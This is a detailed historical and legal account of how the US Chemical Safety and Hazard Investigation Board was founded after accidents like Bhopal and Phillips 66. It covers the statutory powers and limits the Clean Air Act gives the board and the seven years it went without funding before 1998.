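# The founding and statutory design of the US Chemical Safety Board

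## Chemical disasters and the case for a separate investigator, 1984 to 1990

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) is a small independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents at industrial plants. Its staff work out why a release, fire or explosion happened, and the board publishes the findings and recommends changes to companies, regulators and others. It cannot write safety rules, fine a company or decide who was at fault. Congress created the board in the Clean Air Act Amendments of November 1990 but gave it no working budget for seven years, so the CSB dates the start of its operations to January 1998.

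Two federal regulators already dealt with chemical plants when Congress took up the idea. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pollution and, under the same 1990 amendments, accidental releases of dangerous chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, sets and enforces workplace safety rules. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), by contrast, investigates plane crashes, derailments and pipeline ruptures and recommends changes, which a regulator such as the Federal Aviation Administration may or may not adopt.

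After an explosion, a regulator has to establish whether the company broke a rule, because a penalty depends on it. An investigator tries to find out why the explosion happened. The causes may include a rule that was too weak or something no rule covers, such as a misleading instrument or a confusing procedure, so a plant can explode even when it complies with every requirement.

### Four accidents

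On December 2, 1984, water got into a storage tank at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and set off a runaway reaction. More than 40 tons of highly toxic methyl isocyanate escaped into the surrounding neighborhoods, according to the National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012). Montgomery (1986), in *Reducing the Risk of Chemical Accidents*, put the death toll at 2,000 or more, mostly nearby residents, but later estimates are higher.

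In August 1985 a tank overheated at another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia, and released a cloud of aldicarb oxime, a pesticide ingredient. Nobody died, but more than a hundred people needed treatment.

Montgomery, a lawyer at the Environmental Law Institute, reviewed the federal statutes and found that the government could do very little about such accidents. No agency could make a plant change its processes to prevent a sudden release. The Toxic Substances Control Act came closest, since EPA could arguably have used it to ban a chemical too dangerous to handle, but EPA had never used it against accidental releases. The agency's main response to Bhopal was a voluntary program, announced in June 1985, that gave towns a list of 403 acutely hazardous chemicals and guidance on emergency planning, but no money. In 1986 Congress made emergency planning and public disclosure compulsory.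 Fire departments could now find out what chemicals a plant stored, but plants still did not have to make leaks less likely.

The problem extended beyond rare catastrophes. Montgomery cited an EPA study of 6,928 accidental releases in the United States, which together had killed 138 people and injured 4,717. Three quarters of the releases occurred at fixed sites and the rest in transport.

Two explosions near Houston followed. On October 23, 1989, during maintenance on a reactor at the Phillips 66 plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, more than 85,000 pounds of flammable gas escaped through an open valve and ignited within about two minutes. The explosion killed 23 workers and injured more than 130, the Labor Department reported to the president in OSHA's *Implications for Safety and Health in the Petrochemical Industry* (1990).

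On July 5, 1990, a wastewater tank exploded at ARCO Chemical's plant in Channelview, killing 17 workers. The company said oxygen had built up above the liquid in the tank, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *ARCO SPELLS OUT CAUSE OF CHANNELVIEW BLAST* (1991). The analyzer that should have detected the oxygen had failed in a way that led operators to think they were running safely.

There is direct evidence that Bhopal influenced Congress, although it comes from a later document. A 1999 U.S. Senate report described the risk-management part of the 1990 law as a reaction to a series of releases, of which Bhopal was the most notable. Montgomery named Institute alongside Bhopal as what the House and Senate were responding to with the 1986 planning law. The ARCO explosion came up on the House floor within two weeks, and the Congressional Record index lists remarks on it for July 17, 1990, under *CHEMICAL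 INDUSTRIES*. But the Senate committee that made the case for the board named none of the four accidents in its discussion of the board.

The Texas explosions also came too late to explain why the board was first proposed. In February 1988, twenty months before the Phillips explosion, NTSB chairman Jim Burnett was already writing to the committee about how his agency and the proposed chemical board would share information. The two explosions happened while Congress was working on the legislation and probably made the board harder to drop, but the evidence for that is mostly their timing.

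### The two arguments for independence

The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works set out its reasons in Senate Report 101-228 of 1989. The passage on the board appears in the U.S. Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History*.

The committee first argued that an agency that both writes the rules and investigates accidents would be unlikely to conclude quickly that its rules were inadequate, because that would be a finding against itself. It also argued that investigators with enforcement duties concentrate on violations, which they can act on, and neglect contributing causes that they cannot penalize. The committee expected most accidents to have several causes, and it wanted the new board to look at every contributing circumstance that somebody could change, whether or not it was illegal.

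The committee cited no chemical accident in support of this. The Phillips inquiry, which OSHA was conducting at the time, is a fair test, and the result is mixed. OSHA looked for both the causes of the explosion and violations of the law. In its report to the president, it discussed how the use of contractors had blurred responsibility for safety, and it proposed changes to how it set its own priorities. OSHA also conceded that inspections in 1984 and 1985 had shown a need to look beyond its existing standards. It was therefore able to admit that its rules fell short, but only after 23 deaths and with the Senate already considering a separate investigator.

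The aftermath is better evidence for the committee's side. OSHA proposed fines of $5,666,200 against Phillips. Phillips's own committee concluded that an isolated departure from routine procedures had caused the explosion, and that neither the plant's design nor its safety procedures were to blame. Phillips then contested every citation, as *PHILLIPS HOMES IN ON PASADENA BLAST CAUSE* (1990) reported in Oil & Gas Journal that May. OSHA could not release information from the case while it was pending, according to what appears to be an agency letter republished by J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides.

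This problem differs slightly from the one the committee described. OSHA reported that Phillips officials had cooperated throughout the five-month investigation, and its investigators saw the wider causes. But they presented their account of those causes together with a penalty, which gave the company a financial reason to dispute it. A penalty did not always lead to a dispute. The Los Angeles Times' *Arco Chemical Fined for Fatal Explosion* reported that ARCO agreed to pay $3.48 million and overhaul its safety programs on the day OSHA announced the fine.

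Second, the committee doubted that EPA would use the bill's proposed power to issue accident-prevention rules at all if doing so were optional. The committee had reason for doubt, because between 1970 and 1990 EPA listed only eight hazardous air pollutants for regulation and finished standards for seven of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026).

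Congress's usual remedy for a slow agency is to write the deadlines and the content of the rules into the statute. The committee recognized that deadlines let Congress set priorities, protect an agency from political pressure, and give citizens grounds to sue when it misses one. But the method works best when people understand a problem well and agree on what to do about it, and the committee did not think this was yet true of chemical accidents. Detailed instructions might even do harm. The committee had noticed that when listing a chemical automatically triggered a full set of regulations, the main effect was to discourage EPA from listing it.

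The U.S. Senate committee proposed the board as a substitute for deadlines. The board would investigate accidents and send EPA recommendations, where possible drafted as a rule and with a timetable. The EPA Administrator would have 180 days to respond in writing and would have to explain any refusal. The committee called this arrangement "organizational tension". For it to work, the board had to be independent, because an Administrator who directed the board could prevent it from sending unwelcome recommendations.

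This was a bet that having to answer in public would be enough to make an agency act when it had seldom done so on its own. OSHA's record suggests that the committee was at least right to worry about delay. OSHA dated its work on a rule for managing hazardous chemical processes to 1985 and 1986, but *OSHA UNVEILS CHEMICAL PROCESS SAFETY RULES* (1990), in the trade publication Oil & Gas Journal, traced the effort to the Phillips explosion. Either way, the proposed rule did not appear until July 1990.

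Besides creating the board, the final law instructed EPA to list at least 100 dangerous chemicals and develop accident-prevention programs, as GAO, the congressional audit office, described in 1996. Congress also made the Labor Department's obligations stricter than in the committee's bill, which set no deadline for the Secretary of Labor to answer the board. The enacted text, reproduced in the CSB's *Legislative Authority*, requires the Secretary to give reasons for rejecting all or part of a recommendation.

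### Why the NTSB was the model

The committee had a model in aviation, which had used versions of this arrangement for decades. A 1926 law provided for investigating air accidents and making their causes public. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958, the most important step for the committee's argument, firmly separated writing aviation safety rules from investigating crashes. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 then established the NTSB in its modern form, outside the Department of Transportation and responsible for other kinds of transport as well as aviation.

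When the committee issued its report, the NTSB had about 350 staff and a budget of about $25 million a year. The committee proposed authorizing $12 million a year for the chemical board, a little under half the NTSB's budget.

The committee also drew on aviation in wanting the president to favor nominees who understood "human factors", meaning how operators make mistakes and how training or procedures can prevent them. It thought the United States had fallen behind other countries in this field, except in aviation. The ARCO explosion some months later, in which operators trusted a failed instrument, was the kind of accident the committee had in mind.

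The analogy with aviation is weaker on regulation, because an aviation investigator has one obvious regulator to address. Congress counted 14 agencies with some part in preventing chemical accidents, according to the chemical safety writer Cheremisinoff, quoting the Senate report. The Senate committee wanted to improve accident prevention and reduce duplicate requirements for companies.

The chemical industry agreed, though it supported a narrower role for the board than the committee planned. According to the committee's account of the hearings, companies wanted federal accident prevention to be coordinated and thought a body like the board might be the best one to do it. The committee also wanted the board to push EPA into issuing more rules.

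Industry may have had another reason to prefer an outside investigator. When the board was about to open in 1998, Oil & Gas Journal's *Chemical safety board* reported the argument that manufacturers were reluctant to give accident information to the agencies that regulate them. The 1990 law also kept the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which must have made the board more appealing to industry.

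### From S. 816 to the enacted law

The first version of the board was much less independent than the committee's arguments required. It appeared in S. 816, the Toxics Release Prevention Act, which was introduced in the Senate on April 18, 1989, according to the catalogue of OSTI, a federal technical information office. The EPA Administrator and the Secretary of Labor, whose agencies' rules the board might have to criticize, would each appoint two of its five members. Only the chair would need a presidential nomination and a Senate vote.

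The committee rewrote this before sending its own bill, S. 1630, to the full Senate. It cut the board to three members, all nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate for five-year terms, and allowed the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. It also barred other federal officials, including the White House budget office, from reviewing or changing the board's reports before publication. The board would still sit within EPA for administrative purposes and use the agency's accounting and personnel systems, which the committee expected would help it start quickly.

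The House had its own clean air bill, and both chambers' bills included programs on accidental releases. Negotiators from the two chambers met from July to October 1990 to settle the differences, according to EPA's *Overview* of the amendments. The Senate approved the resulting bill by 89 votes to 10 on October 27 (Voteview, *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 636*), and President George H. W. Bush signed it on November 15.

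The final text restored the five members proposed in S. 816 but kept the committee's method of choosing them. The president nominates all five and the Senate confirms them, as J. J. Keller notes, so neither EPA nor the Labor Department appoints any members.

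## What the 1990 law gives the board and what it withholds

Congress put the board's whole charter in one paragraph of the Clean Air Act, section 112(r)(6), codified at 42 U.S.C. 7412(r)(6). The paragraph has nineteen subparagraphs, (A) to (S), and the U.S. Code lists no amendment to it since 1990.

Subparagraph (A) makes the board independent, and (B) gives it five members. The president must choose them for their technical qualifications, professional standing and knowledge of accident reconstruction, safety engineering, human factors, toxicology or air pollution regulation. Each serves five years. One member is the chair, who as chief executive runs the agency from day to day.

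Subparagraph (B) keeps the committee's grounds for removing a member: inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Subparagraph (R) repeats these grounds and extends them to the board's staff. Neither passage contains the word "only", so a member's protection from dismissal over an unwelcome report depends on reading the list as complete.

The Senate committee's bill gave more detail on how the board would run. Members could have stayed on after their five-year terms until a successor took office, and only a majority of the full board could have issued a report or recommendation. The other members would also have overseen the chair's management, according to the U.S. Senate report. The enacted law omits these provisions, so a seat can fall empty when a term ends. Subparagraph (N) leaves the board to write its own procedural rules.

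### Which accidents the board covers

Under (C)(i), the board must investigate, "or cause to be investigated", any accidental release that kills or seriously injures someone or causes substantial property damage. It must then report the cause or probable cause to the public in writing. Paragraph (r)(2) defines an accidental release as an unanticipated emission of a regulated substance, or another extremely hazardous substance, into the ambient air from a stationary source. This excludes a fatal fall from a ladder at a refinery, because nothing escaped, and a routine discharge from a chimney, because the operator expected it.

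The Senate committee had wanted the board to cover accidents with any chemical substance. Congress chose the narrower phrase "extremely hazardous substance" but did not define it alongside the other terms. The board has since defined it very broadly in its reporting rule, *Reporting of Accidental Releases* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), as any substance that may cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage. The rule also counts the air inside a plant as ambient air. It treats an injury as serious if it requires hospital admission or an overnight stay in the hospital, and property damage as substantial if it amounts to $1 million or more.

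The law is less clear about how much choice the board has over what to investigate. Read literally, (C)(i) requires it to investigate every fatal release in the country. But (E) adds that the board may "in no event" forgo an investigation when a release kills or seriously injures members of the public, or could have caused substantial property damage or a number of public casualties. That sentence would add little if the board already had to investigate all such releases, so Congress may have expected it to leave some accidents that hurt only workers to other agencies. The sentence could also just mean that the board must investigate these releases even when another agency is doing so.

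The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) between the board and OSHA, which subparagraph (E) of the law required, commits neither agency to investigate any particular incident. The board may also rely on information that other agencies collect instead of visiting the site.

Subparagraph (F) allows the board to study a hazard before an accident occurs. Subparagraph (H) required a report on hazard assessments by May 1992, and subparagraph (K) required one on accident-prevention rules by November 1992. EPA had to consider the second report before issuing its own rules. Both deadlines passed while the board had no budget.

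Transport accidents go mainly to the NTSB. Subparagraph (E) required the two boards to sign an agreement naming the NTSB as lead investigator for transport-related releases, and it bars the CSB from investigating marine oil spills that the NTSB is authorized to investigate. The agreement came in December 2002. The NTSB announced that it would lead investigations of accidents during transit, loading and unloading, while the CSB would investigate those during processing, handling and storage.

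The chemical board can still obtain information when the NTSB is the lead agency. In the 1988 letter that the Senate committee quoted, NTSB chairman Jim Burnett expected the chemical board to get prompt access to his agency's data, so that companies would not have to answer the same request twice. The chemical board would be free to ask for anything else it needed.

Subparagraph (C)(iii) also orders the board to write a rule requiring companies to report accidental releases, which is the closest the board comes to being a regulator. The board issued the rule only in February 2020, a year after a court order that the law firm Akin Gump covered in *Don’t Just Investigate; Promulgate!* (2019). A plant's owner or operator has eight hours to report. An operator that has already reported to the National Response Center, the government's hotline for spills, can instead send the board the report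 number within 30 minutes. Subparagraph (O) makes it unlawful not to report, but EPA enforces the requirement rather than the board.

### Getting information, and going to court for it

Subparagraph (L) contains the main investigative powers. The board can use them itself or delegate them to a member, an administrative law judge or a designated employee.

Under (L)(ii), an investigator who shows credentials and a written notice of inspection authority may enter any property where a release has caused a death, serious injury or substantial property damage. Once inside, the investigator may inspect records, equipment and controls at reasonable times, take samples, and do anything else necessary for a proper investigation. Employees and their representatives have the same right to take part as they would in an OSHA inspection.

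Under (L)(i), the board can hold hearings, put witnesses under oath, and issue administrative subpoenas, which are legal demands for testimony or documents that an agency can send without first asking a court. A witness under subpoena may bring a lawyer, who can object that a question goes beyond the investigation or that the witness has a legal privilege not to answer. The board's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations allow the lawyer few other interruptions.

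The board can also order anyone who produces, processes, handles or stores extremely hazardous substances to answer written questions by a deadline and in the form it chooses. An investigator can use this power to get a maintenance history or a list of past alarms without calling a witness.

The right of entry in (L) applies only after a serious accident. To study a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone, the board has to rely on (M), which lets it use any of EPA's powers to gather information, including the subpoena power.

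The board cannot punish a company that refuses to comply with a subpoena. Under 42 U.S.C. 7607(a), the EPA subpoena provision, the United States applies to a federal district court, which notifies the company and can then order it to comply. A company that defies the order risks being held in contempt of court. Judges generally enforce an administrative subpoena if the agency has authority over the matter, the information is reasonably relevant, and the demand is not unreasonably broad or burdensome.

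Subparagraph (O) gives the board a more direct way to enforce its requests for information from a plant's owner or operator. It treats them as if EPA had made them and lets either the board's chair or EPA enforce them. In practice, the board has relied on the Justice Department. The United States petitioned on the board's behalf when the drilling company Transocean resisted subpoenas about the Deepwater Horizon disaster, as Judge Reavley (2014) recounted in *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated*. After a later dispute with ExxonMobil, the board thanked the department's environmental lawyers for representing it. This arrangement gives a small agency experienced litigators, but it also requires another part of the executive branch to agree to represent the board.

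### Recommendations that require an answer

Under clause (C)(ii), the board makes recommendations to Congress, to federal, state and local agencies, and to "other interested persons", which in practice includes companies and trade associations. It may attach a draft rule or order to a recommendation, but it cannot force a plant to install a valve or force EPA to require one.

Subparagraph (I) requires EPA to respond to a board recommendation within 180 days. The response must state whether EPA will start writing a rule or issue orders to implement the recommendation in full or in part, or will decline to do so. The Administrator must give reasons for refusing a recommendation, accepting only part of it, or departing from the board's timetable.

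Subparagraph (J) gives the Secretary of Labor nearly the same duty, though it does not mention departures from the timetable. The committee's bill lacked this deadline, and Congress seems to have added it in a hurry, since (J) at one point calls for a response from the "Administrator" about what the Secretary will do. The Code's editors suggest reading "Secretary" there, and the drafters most likely copied the sentence from (I).

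The law requires EPA to respond to the board's recommendations within 180 days, but it sets no penalty for a late response and no standard for judging EPA's reasons. A refusal within the deadline satisfies the law, though the committee expected EPA to adopt most recommendations promptly and refuse only for good cause. Companies and state agencies that receive recommendations do not have to reply.

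Subparagraph (S) lets Congress keep track by requiring an annual report that covers the board's recommendations for legislative or administrative action and what EPA, Labor and other agencies did about them. The report only helps if someone in Congress or the press pays attention to it.

### Keeping other officials out

Subparagraph (R) keeps the committee's ban on other agencies reviewing the board's reports and also bars courts from reviewing them. No official can require the board to submit its recommendations, testimony or budget requests for approval before they go to Congress. Board members and staff take no direction from EPA, the Labor Department or any other agency in their investigative work.

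When the board sends a budget request to the president or the White House budget office, the law requires it to send Congress a copy at the same time. Members of Congress can then see both what the board wanted and what the president decided to ask for. The law does not guarantee the board any funding, since the president can still propose less and Congress can appropriate nothing.

Under (P), the EPA Administrator must provide the support and facilities the board needs to operate, so the board has to ask for office space from an agency it may criticize.

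### All the causes, and no blame

Section 112(r)(6) requires the board to determine facts, circumstances and causes, and it does not use the words "blame" or "fault." The no-blame principle comes from the Senate committee's explanation of the board's job. The committee wrote that a court was responsible for apportioning blame and fixing liability. The board was to give a precise, factual account of why an accident happened so that people could prevent the next one.

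The committee called its search for every contributing circumstance the "all cause" approach. Under this approach, investigators should not stop at a single cause that was necessary or sufficient for the accident. The committee accepted that some causes would remain uncertain and was content for a report to say that something "may have been an influencing factor".

Suppose a plant keeps a flammable solvent in two tanks. Near the end of a night shift, an operator starts pumping solvent into the full tank. The high-level alarm fails to sound, and the tank overflows. The vapor reaches a motor and ignites, killing a contractor. An inspector looking for violations finds that the company skipped the alarm's annual test, which a safety rule requires. The company pays a fine and fixes the alarm.

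An investigator looking for all the causes would record the skipped test too, but would keep going. The display screens for the two tanks look almost identical, and operators had already confused them twice that year without harm. Before it failed, the alarm had gone off falsely so often that the night shift ignored it, so a working alarm might not have saved anyone. The overflow pipe empties beside a walkway, which is legal. The investigator would recommend different screens, an automatic shutoff and a safer place for the pipe to drain. These findings would also help a plant that tests its alarms every year but has the same confusing screens.

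In that example, the all-cause report still reveals that the company skipped a test. The committee listed "actions" and "omissions" among the things the board should identify, and a reader can usually work out whose they were. The investigation is no-blame because the board does not decide whether the conduct was negligent or what anyone should pay for it.

OSHA and the board tried to keep this distinction clear at accident sites. Under their 1998 agreement, the board interviews witnesses and requests documents separately from OSHA, unless the company or witness prefers otherwise, so that nobody mistakes its inquiry for part of an enforcement case. But the board also agreed to coordinate its public statements and reports with OSHA, where possible, to avoid jeopardizing OSHA's enforcement.

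A company that cooperates also takes some risk. The board cannot impose civil or criminal liability, and in that sense the CSB's *Agency Roles and Responsibilities* is right that no such liability is associated with its investigations. But under (Q), the board's records are available to EPA, the Labor Department, Congress and the public, except for information whose disclosure would substantially harm a company's competitive position. The exception never covers data on what the plant released, and it does not stop officials from using confidential records in Clean Air Act proceedings.

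### The litigation bar

The law gives companies firmer protection against private lawsuits. Under subparagraph (G), the litigation bar, "no part of the conclusions, findings, or recommendations of the Board" may serve as evidence or be "used" in a suit for damages over the accident.

The Senate committee had two reasons for keeping the board's conclusions out of injury lawsuits. First, the board needs the full cooperation of plant owners and equipment suppliers, who will hold back if an injured person can later use its conclusions against them. Second, the board can publish a probable cause based on a reasonable inference, which is a looser standard of evidence than a civil court's. The committee did not want a jury to give such a finding the same weight as evidence that had met the court's standard.

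The bar covers suits for damages, so by its terms it does not apply to criminal prosecutions or a regulator's case for a penalty. It also does not cover the underlying facts. The board's regulation, *Testimony by Employees in Legal Proceedings* (2001), lets investigators testify about what they personally observed or learned if the information is not reasonably available elsewhere. In a damages case, they may testify only once, by deposition or in writing, after the board has published its report. They may not give opinions, even in a criminal case.

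The committee also protected claimants by instructing the board to preserve evidence carefully for later lawsuits and to run laboratory tests in ways that would not jeopardize those suits. It pointed out that its bill did not exclude claimants' and insurers' representatives from accident sites, whereas aviation investigators had been able to keep them away from crash sites. These assurances appear in the committee's report but not in the enacted text, so a claimant would have more difficulty enforcing them than a company would have enforcing (G).

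The obvious objection to the bar is that it keeps people hurt by an accident from using the best available expert account of it in their lawsuits. The government may have spent years and a good deal of money finding out why a tank exploded, but a widow who sues the plant has to hire engineers to establish the cause again, against a company that can afford more of them.

A plaintiff suing the company cannot show the jury the board's conclusions, but she keeps access to the evidence. Her lawyer can question witnesses, demand company documents and have an expert examine the equipment. The board publishes its reports, and its testimony rule includes directions for finding them and the investigation files, although the words "or used" in subparagraph (G) leave some doubt about how far a lawyer may use them. The company likewise cannot show the jury a board finding that its equipment worked properly.

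Fairness to the company is a better argument than the committee's point about standards of evidence. Judges could deal with a looser standard by telling jurors to give the report less weight. But under (R) no court can review a board report, so a company cannot get a mistaken finding overturned. Letting that finding decide a multimillion-dollar case would be hard to defend. The argument about cooperation is also plausible, but the committee offered no evidence for it, and the board can subpoena companies that do not cooperate. Excluding the reports does hurt claimants, especially those who cannot pay for experts.

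The idea of keeping the board's findings out of damages suits came from aviation law. The NTSB's equivalent, 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), goes back to the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 and excludes any part of an NTSB accident report from such suits. The board's version, subparagraph (G), ends by referring to matters mentioned in "such report", although it has not mentioned one. The drafters probably borrowed the ending of the aviation provision and rewrote the beginning.

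The NTSB's bar on evidence protects a document, but Congress reworded it for the CSB to protect certain kinds of statement. A CSB conclusion is therefore arguably inadmissible wherever it appears, including in a letter or at a press conference. But a purely descriptive passage in a CSB report, such as one giving the diameter of a pipe, might be admissible unless it counts as one of the "findings".

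In practice the two agencies have departed from their statutes in opposite directions. The NTSB separates the board's probable-cause report from its investigators' factual reports, and under its rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (1998), parties can use the factual reports in court. Under its own testimony rule, the CSB treats (G) as excluding its investigative reports altogether. On that reading, the family of someone killed at a chemical plant has to assemble the facts from depositions and documents, without the kind of official account that the family of a plane crash victim can give the jury.

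## Seven years without a working budget, 1990 to 1998

Congress has to act twice before a federal agency can operate. An authorization creates the agency and permits spending on it. An appropriation, usually part of an annual bill, provides the money, and the Constitution forbids drawing money from the Treasury without one. The Clean Air Act Amendments authorized the CSB in November 1990, but the annual spending bills included no money for it until fiscal 1998, which began in October 1997.

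A board without an appropriation still exists in law. The president can nominate members, the Senate can confirm them, and their terms start to run. But the members cannot hire investigators, rent an office or send anyone to an accident. *Appropriations for FY1998*, a Congressional Research Service report (Snook 1997), explains that the yearly appropriations process starts with the president's budget request. The president therefore has a large say in how long a board goes without money. If the president requests none, the board's supporters in Congress have to find the money themselves.

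The Senate committee's bill would have authorized $12 million a year, or $84 million over the seven years. Congress reportedly provided $1 million, which the 1990 amendments gave to EPA to set up the board. The yearly spending table in OpenTheBooks' *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board* has no figure for the board until 1998, when it shows $4 million.

### Nine nominees

President Bush took almost 22 months to propose any members, and accounts conflict on whether he appointed any. Oil & Gas Journal reported in January 1998 that he had appointed three. A Washington Post article from October 1997 said he had named none. The article appears in *Comments on US Chemical Safety Board Proposed Action on Recommendation* (2016), a filing by Change to Win, a federation of labor unions.

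Both were wrong, according to the official list of nominations in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1992). Bush nominated three people on September 9, 1992, with Lewis Crampton as chair, and a fourth on October 8. The Senate had confirmed none of them when Bush lost the election that November. On January 5, 1993, he resubmitted several earlier nominations to the Senate, but none for the board.

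None of the four people Bush chose ever served. The White House's *President Names Dr. Isadore Rosenthal as a Member* (1994) said that the five people President Clinton chose that year would be the board's first members if the Senate confirmed them. The Oil & Gas Journal article also dates the board's creation to the mid-1990s, which can't be right if Bush was choosing members in 1992.

Clinton chose Paul Hill, who ran a chemical safety institute in Charleston, West Virginia, as chair. His other choices were two federal health specialists, Devra Lee Davis and Gerald Poje; Andrea Kidd Taylor, an industrial hygienist at the United Auto Workers; and Isadore Rosenthal, a former safety director at the chemical company Rohm and Haas. A Senate committee approved Hill, Davis and Poje on October 5, 1994, and the full Senate confirmed them the next day, according to the Congressional Record index under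 *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board*.

In January 1995, the administration asked EPA and OSHA to do the board's job. The new members kept working elsewhere. "I'm a lady in waiting," Davis told the Post in 1997. Hill's five-year term kept running, and more than three years of it had passed before the board opened.

### The case against paying for a board

The administration made the change as part of "reinventing government", its program for streamlining federal agencies. It argued that the government already had two agencies able to investigate chemical accidents and did not need to pay for a third. White House chief of staff Erskine Bowles wrote in July 1997 that the joint program was "successfully fulfilling its responsibilities". An EPA spokeswoman said that duplicating the two agencies' efforts was "not a wise expenditure of public funds". Both statements appear in the Post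 articles that Change to Win reprinted.

The joint program certainly duplicated the board's mandate. Its stated objective, finding and reporting the causes of serious accidents, was in almost the same words that the 1990 law uses for the board's main duty. But the board's mandate came first, and the administration itself had created the joint program.

It had also copied the board's duty without its powers, so EPA and OSHA had to work under their existing authority, and 23 states ran their own workplace safety programs in place of federal OSHA. After a refinery explosion in Martinez, California, killed one worker and injured 44 in January 1997, a jurisdictional dispute with state investigators kept EPA's team out of the plant for six months. When chemicals exploded at the Hanford nuclear weapons site that May, OSHA declined to investigate because it lacked the authority, according to the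 Environmental Defense Fund's *National Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Created* (1997).

The program was slow even where it had access. EPA and OSHA did not agree in writing on how to work together until December 1996, and in September 1997 they were still developing a procedure for conducting investigations. By then they had looked into what they considered the 11 most significant accidents of the previous three years and had published one report, on an accident at a Terra Industries plant. EPA produced it without federal OSHA because the plant was in Iowa, one of the 23 states that ran their own workplace safety programs.

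### The explosion at Napp Technologies

The first full test of the joint program was an explosion in Lodi, New Jersey. Napp Technologies mainly made pharmaceuticals, but in April 1995 it was mixing a batch of powder for another company, Technic, which sold it for recovering gold from liquids. About two thirds of the mix was sodium hydrosulfite and a fifth was aluminum. Both react with water, and Napp was blending them in a rotating steel vessel with a water-filled jacket and a water-cooled seal.

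The *EPA/OSHA Joint Chemical Accident Investigation Report* reconstructed what happened. The mixing should have taken less than an hour but went on for nearly 24. Operators noticed the blender getting hotter and giving off a foul smell. Water or heat had most likely got into the powder by accident. Wet sodium hydrosulfite breaks down and releases heat, sulfur dioxide and more water, so the reaction kept itself going until the heat set off the aluminum as well.

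On the morning of April 21, Napp sent workers in to empty the blender. *America's Industrial Accident Investigators* (Johnson, 2017) recounts that Jim Gannon and his friend Buster McKenzie both volunteered to check the process room and argued over who should go. McKenzie went in. Gannon was waiting in the hallway when the mixture ignited at about 7:45, and he survived with severe burns.

McKenzie and three others died at the plant, and a fifth worker died several days later. The fire destroyed most of the plant and some nearby businesses. About 300 people had to leave their homes and a school, and contaminated firefighting water ran into the Saddle River.

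The report listed six causes. Napp had noted in its hazard analysis that the ingredients reacted with water, but it had not properly considered where water might come from or how to stop a reaction inside the blender. The blender was the wrong equipment for these materials. Napp's procedures did not adequately cover an emergency shutdown, and nobody had trained its fire brigade for this kind of emergency. The company sent people back in without knowing whether emptying the blender would make things worse. Technic and Napp had also communicated poorly about the hazards. The safety data sheets that Technic supplied gave conflicting emergency advice, to flood hot sodium hydrosulfite with water but to keep water away from aluminum powder.

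### What critics said of the report

EPA and OSHA released their report on October 21, 1997, two and a half years to the day after the explosion. Senator Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat who lived three miles from the plant, said it contained little that newspaper readers had not known two years earlier. OSHA had published findings in 1995, and an OSHA official conceded that the new report repeated its basic findings in more detail. Lautenberg blamed the delay on legal haggling, and others worried that the agencies were negotiating the cause of the accident with the company.

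Eric Frumin, safety director of the union that represented 70 of the plant's workers, attacked the report for not saying who was to blame. He supported the board even though it would not have assigned blame either.

The critics had a better point about who saw the draft. The agencies had let Napp read and change it, but had not shown it to the workers or to outside experts. The agencies replied that an executive order required them to let a company remove trade secrets, and that Napp's edits had not affected the findings. The order explains why Napp saw the draft, but not why nobody else could have read it after the trade secrets were removed.

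Five outside experts later reviewed the report for EPA. They met the investigators in September 1998 and found that the report appeared to identify the causes correctly. Their chair, Timothy Gablehouse, praised the investigators for doing so even though the explosion had destroyed records and killed many of the people who knew what had happened. The panel thought that everyone with a stake in the accident should have had the same chance as Napp to comment. It also wanted the agencies to consider new rules for water-reactive chemicals and for companies that mix chemicals under contract.

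The Napp report therefore does not show that regulators were unable to find the causes of an accident. It even touched on a weakness in the regulators' own rules, which the Senate committee had thought a regulator would be slow to admit. In it, OSHA and EPA recommended reviewing whether their lists of regulated substances should include more reactive chemicals. But OSHA had already raised the same question in its 1995 findings. "They thought about it in 1995, and they're still thinking about it," Frumin said in one of the articles Change to Win reprinted. The agencies were still considering it when they answered the expert panel. They rejected special rules for contract mixing, saying that existing law already made plant owners responsible for safety.

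Administration officials reasonably asked whether a new board could have done more in the same time on the same small budget. The board's early record offers only a partial answer. By its chair's count, the board finished its first three reports in an average of less than a year each, much faster than the Napp investigation. But it soon had a backlog of its own. In April 1999, GAO found that the board had opened 11 full investigations and published only two reports.

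### Four million dollars and a possible veto

In the summer of 1997, before the Napp report was released, Lautenberg added a provision to the annual spending bill for veterans, housing and independent agencies that moved $4 million from EPA to the board. EPA was spending about the same amount on the joint program. This weakened the administration's argument about cost, since Congress would be moving money from one investigator to another instead of paying for both, although the new agency would still have to spend some of the money on setting itself up.

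The provision had unusually broad support. Its backers in Congress ranged from Henry Waxman, a liberal Democrat from California, to Ted Stevens, a Republican from Alaska. New Jersey's Republican governor, Christine Todd Whitman, supported it, as did residents and labor unions. That fall, 79 environmental, labor and health groups campaigned for the money. A few companies also backed the board, including Marathon Oil and Rohm and Haas.

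The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that had pressed the administration to fund the board, had three replies to the objection that the board would duplicate the work of EPA and OSHA. The first was that the board had the right to enter accident sites, and Martinez is good evidence that this mattered. The second was that companies would be more open with the board than with a regulator, which was plausible but still a prediction in 1997. The third was the Senate committee's argument for independence, which, if accepted, made the overlap the purpose of the board rather than waste.

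The House and Senate agreed on the $4 million, but Clinton could still remove it. A law that took effect in 1997 gave the president a line-item veto, the power to sign a bill and then cancel individual items in it. Without that power, Clinton would have had to reject the whole spending bill, and he was unlikely to reject the budgets of several large agencies over such a small sum. (The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1998.) Administration sources told the Post that the board was on a list of possible cancellations. The White House delayed its decision, partly to see how the Napp report turned out.

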